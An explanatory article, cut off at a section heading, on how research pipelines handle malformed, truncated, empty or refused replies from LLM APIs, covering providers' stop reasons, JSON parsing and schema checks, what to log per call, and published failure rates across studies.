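# Invalid and unparseable outputs from LLM APIs in research: how often they occur and how dropping them can bias results

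## What a research pipeline does with a model's reply

Researchers use large language models, which are programs that produce text in answer to a prompt, both as subjects and as instruments. They have models grade essays, screen forum comments or stand in for survey respondents, and then they count the answers. This requires more answers than anyone could collect by typing into a chat window, so researchers write a pipeline, a chain of programs that sends the prompts, reads the replies and records the answers in a table.

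A model may format its answer in a way that the next program cannot read, leave out part of the answer, reach a length limit or decline the task. Researchers often drop these replies and analyse the rest. How much this harms the results depends on how many replies they drop and whether those differ from the ones they keep.

The unit to count is the *scheduled run*, which is one planned call to a model for a given item, condition, model and repetition. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), for example, tests whether a model that has just answered "no" many times in a conversation becomes more likely to answer "no" again. Each of its 63 test items appears on its own and after conversation histories of three kinds and four lengths, which makes 13 versions. Each version runs ten times, giving 63 × 13 × 10 = 8,190 scheduled runs per model, or 98,280 for the full grid of twelve models.

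### From prompt to table

Suppose a researcher wants to know which forum comments a model considers acceptable. The prompt shows the model a comment and asks for a reply in a fixed form:

    {"verdict": "yes" or "no", "confidence": 0 to 100}

Published prompts look much like this. One in *PIE* (2025), a paper on estimating how well models perform on free-form writing tasks, asks for an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%, "strictly as JSON" and without explanation.

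The researcher's program sends the prompt to an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request a service from another. The provider runs the model on its own computers, and the researcher sees only what comes back. The request also names the model and limits the length of the reply in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Temkit set this limit at 100 tokens.

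Either an error or a response comes back. An error means that the request itself failed, and there is no reply to read. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of the company's developer documentation, gives code 429 for a customer who has exceeded the permitted rate of requests and code 500 for a fault on the server. A response holds the model's text and some bookkeeping. In the layout of Anthropic's API, and leaving out a few fields, a good reply to the example would look like this:

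    {
      "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
      "content": [
        {"type": "text",
         "text": "{\"verdict\": \"no\", \"confidence\": 85}"}
      ],
      "stop_reason": "end_turn",
      "usage": {"input_tokens": 140, "output_tokens": 17}
    }

The model wrote only the string after the second "text". The provider's software supplied everything around it, and this outer layer is well formed even when the model's text is malformed. It includes the *stop reason*, the field that records why generation ended. The value `end_turn` means the model finished its answer, `max_tokens` means the reply reached the length limit, and `refusal` means the request was refused. The corresponding field in one of OpenAI's interfaces is `finish_reason`, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide lists values such as `stop`, `length` and `content_filter`.

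A reply can have a normal stop reason and still be unusable. Anthropic warns that some replies have the stop reason `end_turn` but no content, mostly in conversations where the model has been using tools.

Code called a *parser* then turns the text of the reply into a value for analysis. Here the text should be JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text format for structured data. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines a JSON object as a pair of curly brackets around names and their values. The parser extracts the string "no" and the number 85 from the good reply. Other studies let the model answer in ordinary prose, which is harder to parse. Temkit's parser looks for "yes" or "no" as the opening word, then for set patterns in the first sentence, and finally counts keywords.

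Well-formed JSON can still hold the wrong things, so the pipeline compares it with a *schema*, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types and allowed values that a reply must have. Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a working draft towards an internet standard, describe a schema as a set of rules that sort every possible JSON document into those within a set and those outside it. For the example the rules might be:

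    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "verdict": {"type": "string", "enum": ["yes", "no"]},
        "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
      },
      "required": ["verdict", "confidence"]
    }

The check compares strings character for character, so "No" with a capital letter fails. "85" in quotation marks also fails, because it is a string and the schema requires a number. A confidence of 0.85 passes, although a model that writes 0.85 has very likely used a scale from 0 to 1 by mistake. This mistake is easy to make because another prompt in *PIE* asks for probabilities on that scale.

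If the reply passes, its values go into the table as one row. This is a *valid run*, a scheduled run that yields a usable value, whether or not the value is correct. Valid runs can still contain poor answers. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests whether models stay logically consistent when they judge the risk of bias in medical studies. Llama 3.3 70B produced 626 trials that parsed, as many as any model in the comparison, but its rate of complete consistency on one of the measures was 0.00%.

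A *failed run* is a scheduled run that yields no value the analysis can use, whatever the cause.

### Three replies that fail

In the example, the mildest failure is a correct answer inside a code fence, the line of three backticks that marks a block of code in the formatting language Markdown:

    ```json
    {"verdict": "no", "confidence": 85}
    ```

A person can read this easily, but a strict parser stops at the first backtick because the JSON grammar allows only whitespace before and after the value. Bray also permits parsers to accept forms that are not JSON, however, and many researchers remove the fence before they parse. The same reply can therefore count as a failure in one laboratory and a valid run in another, so any published failure rate depends on both the model and the pipeline.

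Another reply might be `{"verdict": "no"}`. The parser accepts it because it is valid JSON, but the schema check rejects it because `confidence` is missing. A researcher who only needs the share of "yes" verdicts could relax the schema and keep the run.

Refusals reach the pipeline in more than one form. Some of Anthropic's models are paired with safety classifiers, separate filters that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API then returns a successful response with the stop reason `refusal`, and the content is empty if the filter acts before the model has written anything. A model can also decline in its own words, for example "I'm not comfortable rating this comment." Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists this kind as a standard text response, so a program that checks only for the `refusal` stop reason will miss it. OpenAI puts safety refusals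 in a separate field of the response because they might not fit the researcher's schema.

With a strict parser and Anthropic's stop reasons, the results would look like this:

| Reply | Stop reason | Parser | Schema check | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply | `end_turn` | reads an object | passes | no | 85 |
| JSON in a code fence | `end_turn` | error | not reached | blank | blank |
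| Missing field | `end_turn` | reads an object | fails | blank | blank |
| Refusal in the model's words | `end_turn` | error | not reached | blank | blank |
| Refusal by the provider's filter | `refusal` | nothing to read | not reached | blank | blank |

The fenced reply contains a clear verdict and the refusal in the model's own words contains none, but they leave identical rows. A researcher who saved only the parsed values, and not the original text, cannot tell them apart later.

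### Why a study cannot borrow a product's remedies

Much of the published advice on bad replies is for people who build products. Someone who runs a moderation tool needs a usable verdict on each comment, regardless of which attempt or model produces it. If a reply does not fit the schema, the program can resend the request. If the model refuses, a different model may answer, and Anthropic offers a setting that automatically passes a declined request to a second model.

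In a study, the same setting changes which model the researcher is measuring. The response names the model that answered, but a pipeline that doesn't read that field will attribute the substitute model's verdicts to the original. For about an hour after a refusal, later requests in the same conversation may also go straight to the substitute.

A researcher wants to describe how a model behaves over all the runs on the schedule, and the valid runs are the evidence for that description. They have to represent the rest. Pollsters have the same difficulty with people who hang up. Say that the researcher in the example schedules 1,000 runs and gets 900 valid ones, of which 540 have the verdict "yes". The share is 60%. If the 100 failed runs would have split the same way, 60% is also right for the whole schedule. If they were refusals to rate the nastiest comments, and the model would have answered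 "no" to every one, the true share is 54%. Nothing in the 900 valid rows shows which of these is the case. (The general formula comes with the discussion of bias further on.)

Scoring failed replies instead of dropping them can still bias results. *Fallbacks*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, explains that a refused task is scored by default and typically receives a zero. That zero looks the same in the results as a real failure, so a model that declined a task it could have solved appears incapable of it.

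*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* uses a pipeline that sends any reply that is not valid JSON, or that contains an answer code outside the permitted six, to an error queue and tries again. Its metrics cover only the replies that parse. There was a good reason for this, since the aim was to show that scores near zero came from poor reasoning and not from poor formatting. But GPT 5.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B ended up with 626 trials each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 554. Gemini's score is comparable with the others only if the 72 missing trials were, on average, as hard for it as the ones that remain.

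### How many runs fail, and do they differ from the rest?

Anyone who runs such a pipeline, or judges a paper that used one, therefore needs to know what share of the scheduled runs failed and whether the failed runs differ from the valid ones in a way that affects the result.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which compares simulated survey respondents with real ones, lists the rate of invalid outputs among the checks a team should make before relying on simulated answers. That rate depends on whether the total includes only the replies received or all planned runs. Temkit reports that 5,965 of 84,088 responses, or 7.09%, could not be read as "yes" or "no". The full grid, though, has 98,280 runs. Daily quotas cut short the collection for two Gemini models, and a full disk interrupted it for a third model, Qwen3 30B. If the missing runs also count as failures, 20.5%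 of the planned runs produced no readable answer. The rate also varies widely between models, from 0.05% unreadable for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28.4% for Qwen3 30B.

It is harder to establish whether the failed runs differ from the successful ones, because nobody has seen the answers they would have given. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by how the gaps relate to what is missing, as a later section explains. The saved text often gives a first clue. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), researchers asked models to judge people's conduct as good or bad, and several models had high rates of unreadable answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the cause was ethical reluctance to pass judgment. Llama 2 13B mostly ignored the requested format and added long explanations that contained both "good" and "bad". Claude's reluctance may well depend on whom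 it has to judge. Llama's formatting failures may have little to do with the case, though they could also be more common in cases that need more explaining.

Another clue is whether failures are more common in some conditions than in others. In Temkit's study, 9.71% of replies were unreadable when the item was presented alone, against 6.29% to 7.38% after the various conversation histories. The study's result is the difference between these conditions, and the item-alone baseline lost more replies. Many of the unreadable replies were hedges that began with words like "This depends on". Hedges may well come mostly on borderline items, which matter most here because Temkit found an effect about twice as large where a model's answers already varied without any history as where they did not.

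## Sorting failed runs by cause

Before deciding what to do about failed runs, a researcher has to find out why each one failed. The blank rows in the forum example came from a code fence, a missing field and two kinds of refusal. Changing the parser can recover the fenced reply, and a clearer prompt might prevent the missing field. Neither change will produce a verdict from a refusal, because refusing is part of how the model or its provider behaves.

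One reply can fail several checks at once. Suppose the model has written `{"verdict": "no", "conf` when it reaches the token limit. The stop reason records a truncation, the parser reports invalid JSON, and `confidence` is missing, but the truncation caused the other two problems. If the pipeline runs its checks in a fixed order and labels each failed run by the first check it fails, the run gets one cause, and usually the right one:

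1. Did a response arrive? If not, the cause is a rate limit, a timeout, a server error or a rejected request.
2. Does the stop reason, or a separate refusal field, show that something stopped the reply? The cause is then a refusal, a content filter or the length limit.
3. Is there any text? If not, the cause is an empty reply.
4. Does the text parse once the pipeline has removed a fence or surrounding prose? If not, the output is malformed. A reply that contains no JSON at all goes straight to check 6, because it may be a refusal in prose.
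5. Are all the fields present, with the right types and allowed values? If not, the output is also malformed, and the label should name the field.
6. Is the value an answer? If not, the cause is a hedge, a refusal in the model's own words or some other non-answer.

### No response arrives

Rate limits, timeouts and server errors usually have nothing to do with the comment the model had to judge. They come from the network, the provider or a researcher who sent requests too fast. But they tend to occur in bursts, so a pipeline that runs one condition after another can lose much of one condition to a single burst. Timeouts are also more likely for long replies.

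A provider can also reject a request because the researcher set it up incorrectly. OpenAI returns an error if a strict schema uses unsupported features, or if a request for JSON without a schema does not contain the word "JSON". Some models also reject settings that others accept. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra returns an error if the reasoning effort is set to `none`, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Such a request fails on every attempt, so a script that sends identical settings to several models may get no outputs from one of them.

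Software between the researcher and the provider can mislabel the cause of a failure. According to *Object generation failed with OpenAI*, a help page for the AI SDK programming library, an incompatible schema can produce an error with the finish reason `content-filter`. A researcher who trusts that label will blame OpenAI's filter for a mistake in the schema. ScrapeGraphAI-100k, a dataset of web-scraping calls described in the next section, includes rate-limit errors among its schema rejections.

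### How providers signal refusal, filtering and truncation

If a response did arrive, the stop reason is the next thing to check. Providers use different names for similar events, and OpenAI's names differ between its two interfaces, Chat Completions and Responses. The table draws on OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation and Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both prompt and reply, that a model can handle at once.

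| What happened | OpenAI, Chat Completions | OpenAI, Responses | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished | `finish_reason`: `stop` | `status`: `completed` | `stop_reason`: `end_turn` | `finishReason`: `STOP` |
| The reply reached the token limit | `length` | `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` | `max_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| The context window filled up | `length` | `incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` | `model_context_window_exceeded` | no separate value |
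| The model or a safety system refused | text in the field `refusal` | content item of type `refusal` | `refusal`, category in `stop_details` | no separate value |
| A filter stopped the reply | `content_filter` | `incomplete`, reason `content_filter` | `refusal` | `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, `BLOCKLIST`, `SPII`, `RECITATION` or `MODEL_ARMOR` |
| A filter blocked the prompt | no separate value | no separate value | `refusal` | no reply; reason in `promptFeedback.blockReason` |

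When a filter blocks a prompt sent to Google's API, the response contains no candidates (Google's term for replies), and a program that tries to read the first one will crash. The researcher may then record the failure as a bug in the pipeline, when the provider blocked the item. The status code doesn't indicate the block either. According to an answer in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a blocked request returns code 200, which means success.

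Google now recommends the newer *Gemini Interactions API* for new projects. Its responses have a `status`, such as `completed`, `requires_action` or `cancelled`, in place of `finishReason`. The value `requires_action` means that the researcher's program has to run a tool before the model can continue. Anthropic's counterpart is `tool_use`, and its `pause_turn` means that a tool on Anthropic's side has reached its limit of rounds, ten by default. Runs with any of these three values have not failed yet, and the pipeline has to continue them.

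### Code that knows only one provider's spelling

Suppose a researcher writes a pipeline for OpenAI's Chat Completions API, where a truncated reply has the finish reason `length`, and later adds Claude and Gemini. The token limit is too low for all three models and cuts off 30 of every 1,000 replies from each. The code counts the 30 truncations for OpenAI's model, but it does not recognise Claude's `max_tokens` or Gemini's `MAX_TOKENS`, so it passes those replies to the parser, which rejects them. The paper then reports 30 more malformed replies each for Claude and Gemini than for OpenAI's model, and readers wrongly conclude that those two are worse at writing JSON.

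The stop reasons for the same model can differ between services. Researchers can also reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, where the stop reasons in AWS's *MessageStopEvent* include `content_filtered`, `guardrail_intervened` and `malformed_model_output`, but not `refusal`, so a program that checks only for `refusal` will find none there.

Some client libraries discard information needed to sort failed runs by cause. *Enum StopReason*, a reference page for a library in the Rust programming language, lists six known stop reasons and a seventh, `Other`, for everything else. Filling the context window is not one of the six, so a reply cut off for that reason is recorded as `Other`. Because the library does not keep the provider's original string, nobody can tell afterwards that the reply was truncated.

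A better design translates every provider's values into one shared vocabulary and stores the original string next to the translation. Strands Agents, a framework for building AI agents, has such a vocabulary, with separate values for a refusal, a content filter and a guardrail (a rule that blocks certain content). Values that the code does not recognize should go into a separate category for manual review. Anthropic's sample code instead treats any unlisted value as a finished answer, which may suit a chat product but is risky in a study.

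### Refusals and filters

Filters respond to content, so they are more likely than server errors to bias a study. Google Cloud lists separate values for replies that may recite an existing source, may contain sensitive personal information, or contain a term from a configured blocklist. It may also block a prompt because of the language it is written in. A researcher comparing answers in twenty languages could lose most of the runs in one language and few in the others.

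A filtered reply can look like a truncated one. In *Structured output on batch-api giving incomplete results*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported incomplete JSON, and another suspected the token limit. The finish reason was `content_filter`, so raising the limit would not have helped.

A filter can also act after the model has started to answer. Anthropic bills for the output tokens generated before the refusal, and if the reply is streamed, the program may already have received a fragment such as "No, because". A lenient parser would read that as a verdict, so the pipeline should check the stop reason of every reply before parsing it.

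A refusal written by the model is the model's behaviour, but a stop by the provider's filter reflects the provider's policy, unless the researcher configured the blocklist. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models that grade text keep their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. It records refusals flagged by the provider separately from malformed output.

### Truncation, visible and hidden

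Truncated JSON is easy to notice because the closing bracket is missing, but a fragment of prose may pass for an answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that a model that begins with a preamble can reach a tight token limit mid-sentence, and the pipeline then records the fragment as the model's verdict. To avoid this, they gave all 25 models the same limit of 1,024 tokens, though they did not measure how often a tighter limit would have caused problems.

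A truncated reply can lose many items when one call covers a whole batch, but only one when each item has its own call. In *Gemini API returned truncated JSON response for a paid request* (2026), a user describes sending 500 rows of data in one request. The reply broke off in the middle of a row, and the user could recover only 163 rows.

A reply can also run out of tokens before any of it is visible. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, and OpenAI counts these hidden tokens towards the output limit. They can number from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If they use up the limit, the response has the status `incomplete` and no answer in it:

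    {
      "status": "incomplete",
      "incomplete_details": {"reason": "max_output_tokens"},
      "output": [{"type": "reasoning"}]
    }

A limit of 100 tokens, like the one in Temkit's study, is enough for "yes" or "no", but a reasoning model may use more than that on reasoning alone. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

*Responses API* (2026), a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports trials of GPT-5.2-Codex at three levels of reasoning effort, with five trials for each combination of effort and token limit. With a limit of 400 tokens, no replies were blank at low effort, two were blank at medium effort, and all five were blank at high effort. With a limit of 800 tokens, all five high-effort replies to a one-sentence prompt were still blank. Five trials per setting is very few, but the mechanism predicts more blanks at higher effort. The researcher's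 token limit causes these blanks, so a study that compares effort levels under a single limit would lose mostly high-effort runs. It would also lose mostly hard items, because OpenAI's models spend more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones.

The prompt can also cause truncation. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, the older setting that requests JSON without a schema, if no message tells the model to produce JSON, it may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit.

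Stop reasons are not always right, either. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user set a limit of 200 tokens and got a reply that was cut off, yet the response was marked complete and gave no truncation details. Comparing the number of output tokens with the limit catches cases like this.

### Empty replies

The cause of an empty reply with a normal stop reason may be hard to find. Anthropic traces many of its empty replies to how the researcher's program structures the conversation. If the program adds text after every tool result, the model follows the pattern that a user message comes next and ends its turn. Resending the same conversation does not help.

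Other cases have no clear explanation. In *Some notes on the unreliability of LLM APIs*, Wheeler describes a call to a DeepSeek model through Bedrock that would at random return a response with empty content. In *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a developer describes occasional empty replies without any error. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the token limit helped, so hidden reasoning was probably the cause.

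Sometimes a model returns nothing because it fails in combination with the software running it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information*, Hartnett, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked small models on a laptop to turn five fictional doctors' notes into JSON with diagnosis codes. The model gpt-oss 20B answered when the schema was only in the prompt, but it produced no output at all once they turned on schema enforcement in Ollama, the software that ran the models. They dropped the model from the study. Its blank outputs are not evidence of how well it reads a doctor's note.

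### Text that does not parse

The doctors' notes study also shows how many ways there are to spoil JSON. The prompt told the models to use only the structure provided. DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 put a code fence around it every time, gpt-oss did so occasionally, and Mistral 7B never did. Some models added "helpful" text around the object. Llama 3.2 left out commas in two replies. The models also tended to put notes into the field for diagnosis codes, sometimes in the style of comments in Python code:

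    {"diagnostic_code": ["J02.0"]  # strep throat
    }

JSON doesn't allow comments, so a parser rejects a reply containing `"J02.0" # strep throat`. If the model puts the note inside the quotation marks, the parser accepts it, but `"J02.0 # strep throat"` will not match any code in the official list.

Oliveira (2026), in *Less Is More*, found similar problems while building an Android word-guessing game that ran small models on the phone to invent a word and hints as JSON. In early tests, most replies had a code fence, and about 20–30% still did after Oliveira forbade fences in the prompt. Other replies put a sentence such as "Here is your word:" before the JSON. Under 5% contained corrupted characters, which Oliveira attributes to the software that converts tokens into text.

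Both studies used models far smaller than those behind the large commercial APIs, and Oliveira's percentages are rough figures from five days of development. The studies are useful for identifying kinds of failure, but their failure rates should not be used as estimates for hosted models.

Oliveira attributes the code fences to the many code blocks in the models' training data. If the prompt forbade fences, the model failed to follow instructions, but if the prompt only asked for JSON, a parser that rejects the fence is arguably too strict.

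Parsers can also cause failures. Wheeler used the closing bracket as a stop sequence, a string at which the API should end the reply. In rare cases, Anthropic's API returned the bracket anyway, which left an extra bracket and made the JSON invalid. He had never noticed this at work, where he used a more forgiving parser he had written.

### Missing fields and impossible values

A reply can be valid JSON and still have the wrong field names. Oliveira's prompt asked for the fields `word` and `hints`, with the values in the player's language, and some replies came back like this:

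    {"palabra": "gato", "dicas": ["Tem quatro patas", "Ronrona"]}

The model had applied the language instruction to the field names as well as the values, and had mixed Spanish (`palabra`) with Portuguese (`dicas`). Oliveira wrote a parser that ignores the names and guesses each field from the type of its value. With the smaller of the game's two models, about 15–20% of successful parses depended on this parser. In a multilingual study, a pipeline without such a step would lose replies in every language but English.

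Sometimes a prompt's instructions conflict with its examples. Hartnett and colleagues print instructions that ask for `diagnostic_code` and `diagnosis`, but the worked examples for the same task use `diagnostic_codes` and `diagnoses`. A model that copied the examples would fail a check based on the instructions. Unclear field names can also cause failures. When Hartnett and colleagues called a field `chief_complaint_code`, every model except gpt-oss left it blank or filled it with random numbers. After they renamed it `diagnostic_codes`, all the models returned strings that looked like codes, apart from two blank or nonsensical replies.

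Numbers can fall outside the permitted range, as in `{"verdict": "no", "confidence": 110}`. A schema with a maximum catches this. It can't catch every impossible value, because some rules concern several fields at once. Suppose the researcher asks how much each of three concerns contributed to a verdict, as weights that sum to 1:

    {"harm": 0.5, "rudeness": 0.4, "spam": 0.3}

Each weight is between 0 and 1, but the sum is 1.2. The number limits that OpenAI supports in a schema, such as a minimum or a maximum, apply to one number at a time, so they can't constrain a sum. The pipeline needs a separate check that allows some tolerance, or it would reject three weights of 0.33, which sum to 0.99. The researcher chooses the tolerance, and that choice changes the failure rate.

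Models also break rules that require counting. Oliveira asked for a five-letter word and got "ventana", which has seven. Between 30% and 50% of early replies had a word of the wrong length, and firmer instructions reduced this to about 10–15%. The model caused these failures, and Oliveira eventually replaced it with a fixed list of words for this task.

### Replies that do not answer

The last check is about meaning, and a schema helps only partly. If the model writes `{"verdict": "It depends on the forum"}`, the schema's list of allowed values catches the hedge. If the study accepts free text, a keyword parser may find a stray "no" in a hedge and record it as a verdict. A parser can also mistake a number in some refusals for a rating, as the section on parsing shows.

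Either the model or the prompt may cause a hedge. If the prompt allows only "yes" and "no", the model has no valid way to express uncertainty, and a hedge on a borderline comment may be its most accurate answer. Labeling such an output "hedge" rather than "malformed" lets researchers consider that possibility.

In some non-answers, the model reports a problem with a tool or data source. Wheeler asked a Gemini model to use Google Maps data, and it sometimes replied that it could not find any. The API returned no error and the text was well formed, so he noticed the problem only when he read the output. This worried him more than the extra bracket, which at least made the program fail.

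Software can do most of checks 1 to 5, but check 6 requires reading the outputs. In a large study, a person can read a random sample of the failed runs and another of the valid runs, since some outputs counted as valid may be hedges or fragments.

### What to log for every call

The pipeline should save the following for every call, including calls that fail and calls that it later repeats:

- the item, condition, model and repetition, plus the number of the attempt
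- the full request, with the prompt, schema, token limit and reasoning effort
- the times at which the request went out and the response came back
- the HTTP status code and the complete error message, if there was one
- the provider's ID for the response, and the name of the model that answered (`modelVersion` in Google's responses)
- the stop reason exactly as the provider spelled it, with any details, such as Anthropic's `stop_details`, OpenAI's `incomplete_details` or Google's `finishMessage` and `blockReason`
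- the numbers of input, output and hidden reasoning tokens
- the raw response, with the model's text unchanged
- the version of the parser, any repairs it made, the value it extracted and the cause assigned to the run

The raw response matters most, because a researcher who has it can fix a faulty parser and sort all the runs again without paying for new calls. At two kilobytes each, the responses for all 98,280 runs in Temkit's full grid would take up only about 200 megabytes.

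## How often malformed output and refusals occur

With a current hosted model and a simple answer format, usually fewer than 1% of runs fail. The rate of malformed output rises to several per cent when replies must fit a complicated schema, and it can exceed 10% when the pipeline is strict. Refusal rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the prompts, model and provider.

### Malformed output from hosted models

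*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It tested 21 models by putting a passage, a question and a JSON schema in the prompt, then checking whether each reply parsed and fitted the schema. No provider enforced the schema. The benchmark has 5,000 records built on Wikipedia passages, 209 on text from PDF documents and 115 on meeting transcripts.

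The overall pass rate was 0.993 for GPT-5.4, 0.979 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.939 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These averages count records with a hard schema three times and those with a medium schema twice. Wikipedia records carry 93% of the weight, so results on longer, messier texts barely affect the overall rates. On the meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 dropped to 0.869, below Sonnet 4.6 at 0.956. On the PDF text, Gemini 3 Flash Preview dropped to 0.764. The transcript figures are the most relevant for coding interviews, although 115 records is a small sample.

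Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, is in the comparison. The model came sixth overall but 15th on pass rate, so the pass rates don't obviously favour it. They also reran three models on the transcripts with the provider enforcing the schema. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.860 to 0.956, but GPT-5.4 fell from 0.869 to 0.808, a drop of about seven replies.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real calls, in which users rather than benchmark designers chose the schemas. The calls came from ScrapeGraphAI, a software library that has a model copy data from a web page into a schema. In 2025 the library reported these calls to its developers unless the user opted out. Of about 9 million calls, 93% produced a reply that fitted the schema. More than half of the calls used one of two schemas, both for Chinese shopping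 sites, so the 93% depends heavily on those. After the researchers cut the data to at most five calls per schema, 96.5% of the remaining 93,695 replies were valid. The model did not cause every failure, since some pages held only an error message or a test to block bots.

As schemas became more deeply nested, the share of valid replies fell from 98% to 20% at seven or more levels. But 87.4% of the calls in the dataset went to GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. When Brach and colleagues tried newer models on 2,761 test calls, 98.8% of GPT-5.6's replies and 98.3% of Sonnet 4.6's fitted the schema. On the 408 test calls with the deepest schemas, the figures were still 98.0% and 96.8%.

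However, the newer models had the advantage of using the providers' own schema features and of being tested only on tasks for which another model, GPT-5-nano, had already produced a valid reply. The 20% figure is out of date as a warning about current models, but 98% may be too optimistic for a researcher with an unusual schema, since GPT-5.6 reached only 84.4% on the 32 most complex schemas.

Deep nesting probably causes misplaced or missing fields more often than unparseable JSON. *LatentMD* (2026) tested whether models close brackets and quotation marks correctly, and all the JSON parsed for every model and nesting depth. Unlike ScrapeGraphAI-100k, it did not check the JSON against a schema.

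Two valid replies to the same task can also disagree. To make training data, Brach and colleagues had GPT-5-nano repeat part of the extraction and discarded every reply that failed the schema check, which raised validity from 83.7% to 100%. In the fields that the old and new replies shared, 74.4% of the values had changed. Of the changed values, 22.5% differed only in how the model marked missing information, such as "NA" instead of `null`. About 19% differed in substance, such as a different number or date, and these made up 14% of all shared values. Another model did most of this classification, and nobody checked it against human labels. Three of the researchers then compared 100 of GPT-5-nano's valid replies with the web pages and corrected 31.7% of the values. A pipeline that fills its gaps with a second model's replies can therefore reach 100% validity but also change the data.

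Simpler formats fail less often. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models played economic games by choosing among options with labels such as J or F. For every model and game, fewer than 1% of replies lacked a recognisable label. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), models stated a single probability in JSON. One of them, Luna, had a failure rate of 0.06%, including refusals, truncations and empty replies.

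Much higher rates are often largely due to the pipeline. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 hosted models, most of them now old, judge feedback on students' programs. For each judgment, the model also had to repeat the feedback and its line number, which the pipeline matched against the originals. About 18,000 of 193,000 judgments (9.7%) got no label because a field was missing or did not match. More forgiving matching cut this to 3.5%, so nearly two thirds of the failures were usable judgments that the first version of the pipeline could not read.

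*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that 28.2% of attempts failed across nine models that had to follow a schema given only in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures, and the other eight models failed on 9.3% of attempts. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts failed. A model that fails every time most likely repeats one pattern that the check rejects, and reading a few raw replies would usually reveal it. The pipeline let models retry, and 948 of 973 runs completed, leaving 2.6% that failed.

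### Small models and code fences

Small models that researchers run themselves tend to fail more often. Singh and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on their own servers, and 659 of its 5,000 replies to the Wikipedia records (13.2%) were not valid JSON. The share was below 2% for 19 of the 21 models in the benchmark. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), only 3 of 20 replies from Llama-3.1-8B parsed at first. The other 17 had JSON inside Markdown, ordinary prose or a truncated ending. After the researchers changed the parser, all 20 parsed.

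Even when the average failure rate is low, failures can be concentrated in one combination of model and task. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a study of how models choose between hotels, 15 of 61,459 replies failed to parse. All 15 were among the 297 replies in which the small model phi3:mini had to rank its top three hotels, a failure rate of 5.1%. The failure rate also depends on the difficulty of the questions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching parser failed on 5.2% of a small Llama model's answers to one multiple-choice test and on 47.4% of its answers to a harder one.

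Published figures for hosted models rarely separate code fences from other malformed output, and Oliveira's figures come from small models on a phone. Many parsers remove the fence without recording it, so a study's own records may not show how often fences occurred. A researcher who saved the raw replies can count those that contain three backticks.

The table lists the main rates. The failure rates for Singh and colleagues are one minus the weighted pass rates.

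| Study | Task | Models | Output mode and check | Failed | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hosted models* | | | | | |
| Singh and colleagues | answer questions about a text | GPT-5.4; Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 3 Flash Preview | schema in prompt; must parse and fit schema | 0.7%; 2.1%; 6.1% | 5,324 records per model, weighted |
| Brach and colleagues, real calls | copy data from web pages | mostly GPT-4o-mini | users' own settings; must fit schema | 7% | about 9 million calls |
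| Brach and colleagues, test calls | copy data from web pages | GPT-5.6; Sonnet 4.6 | provider's schema feature, then plain JSON if rejected; must fit schema | 1.2%; 1.7% | 2,761 and 2,760 calls |
| *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* | three-step pipeline | nine models | schema in prompt; must fit schema | 28.2% (9.3% without Haiku 4.5) | about 4,000 attempts |
| Jain and colleagues | judge feedback on code | 14 models | JSON format in prompt; fields must match originals | 9.7% (3.5% after repair) | about 193,000 judgments |
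| *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* | choose a move in a game | several providers | text; must contain an option label | under 1% | trials, per model and game |
| *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* | state a probability | Luna | JSON; must hold a number from 0 to 1 | 0.06% | calls in the main experiment |
| *Small or self-run models* | | | | | |
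| Singh and colleagues | answer questions about a text | GPT-OSS-20B | schema in prompt; must parse | 13.2% | 5,000 records |
| *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* | suggest travel destinations | Llama-3.1-8B | JSON; must contain a bracketed array | 85% (0% with new parser) | 20 replies |
| *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* | rank three hotels | phi3:mini | must parse | 5.1% | 297 replies |

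### How rate limits passed for schema rejections

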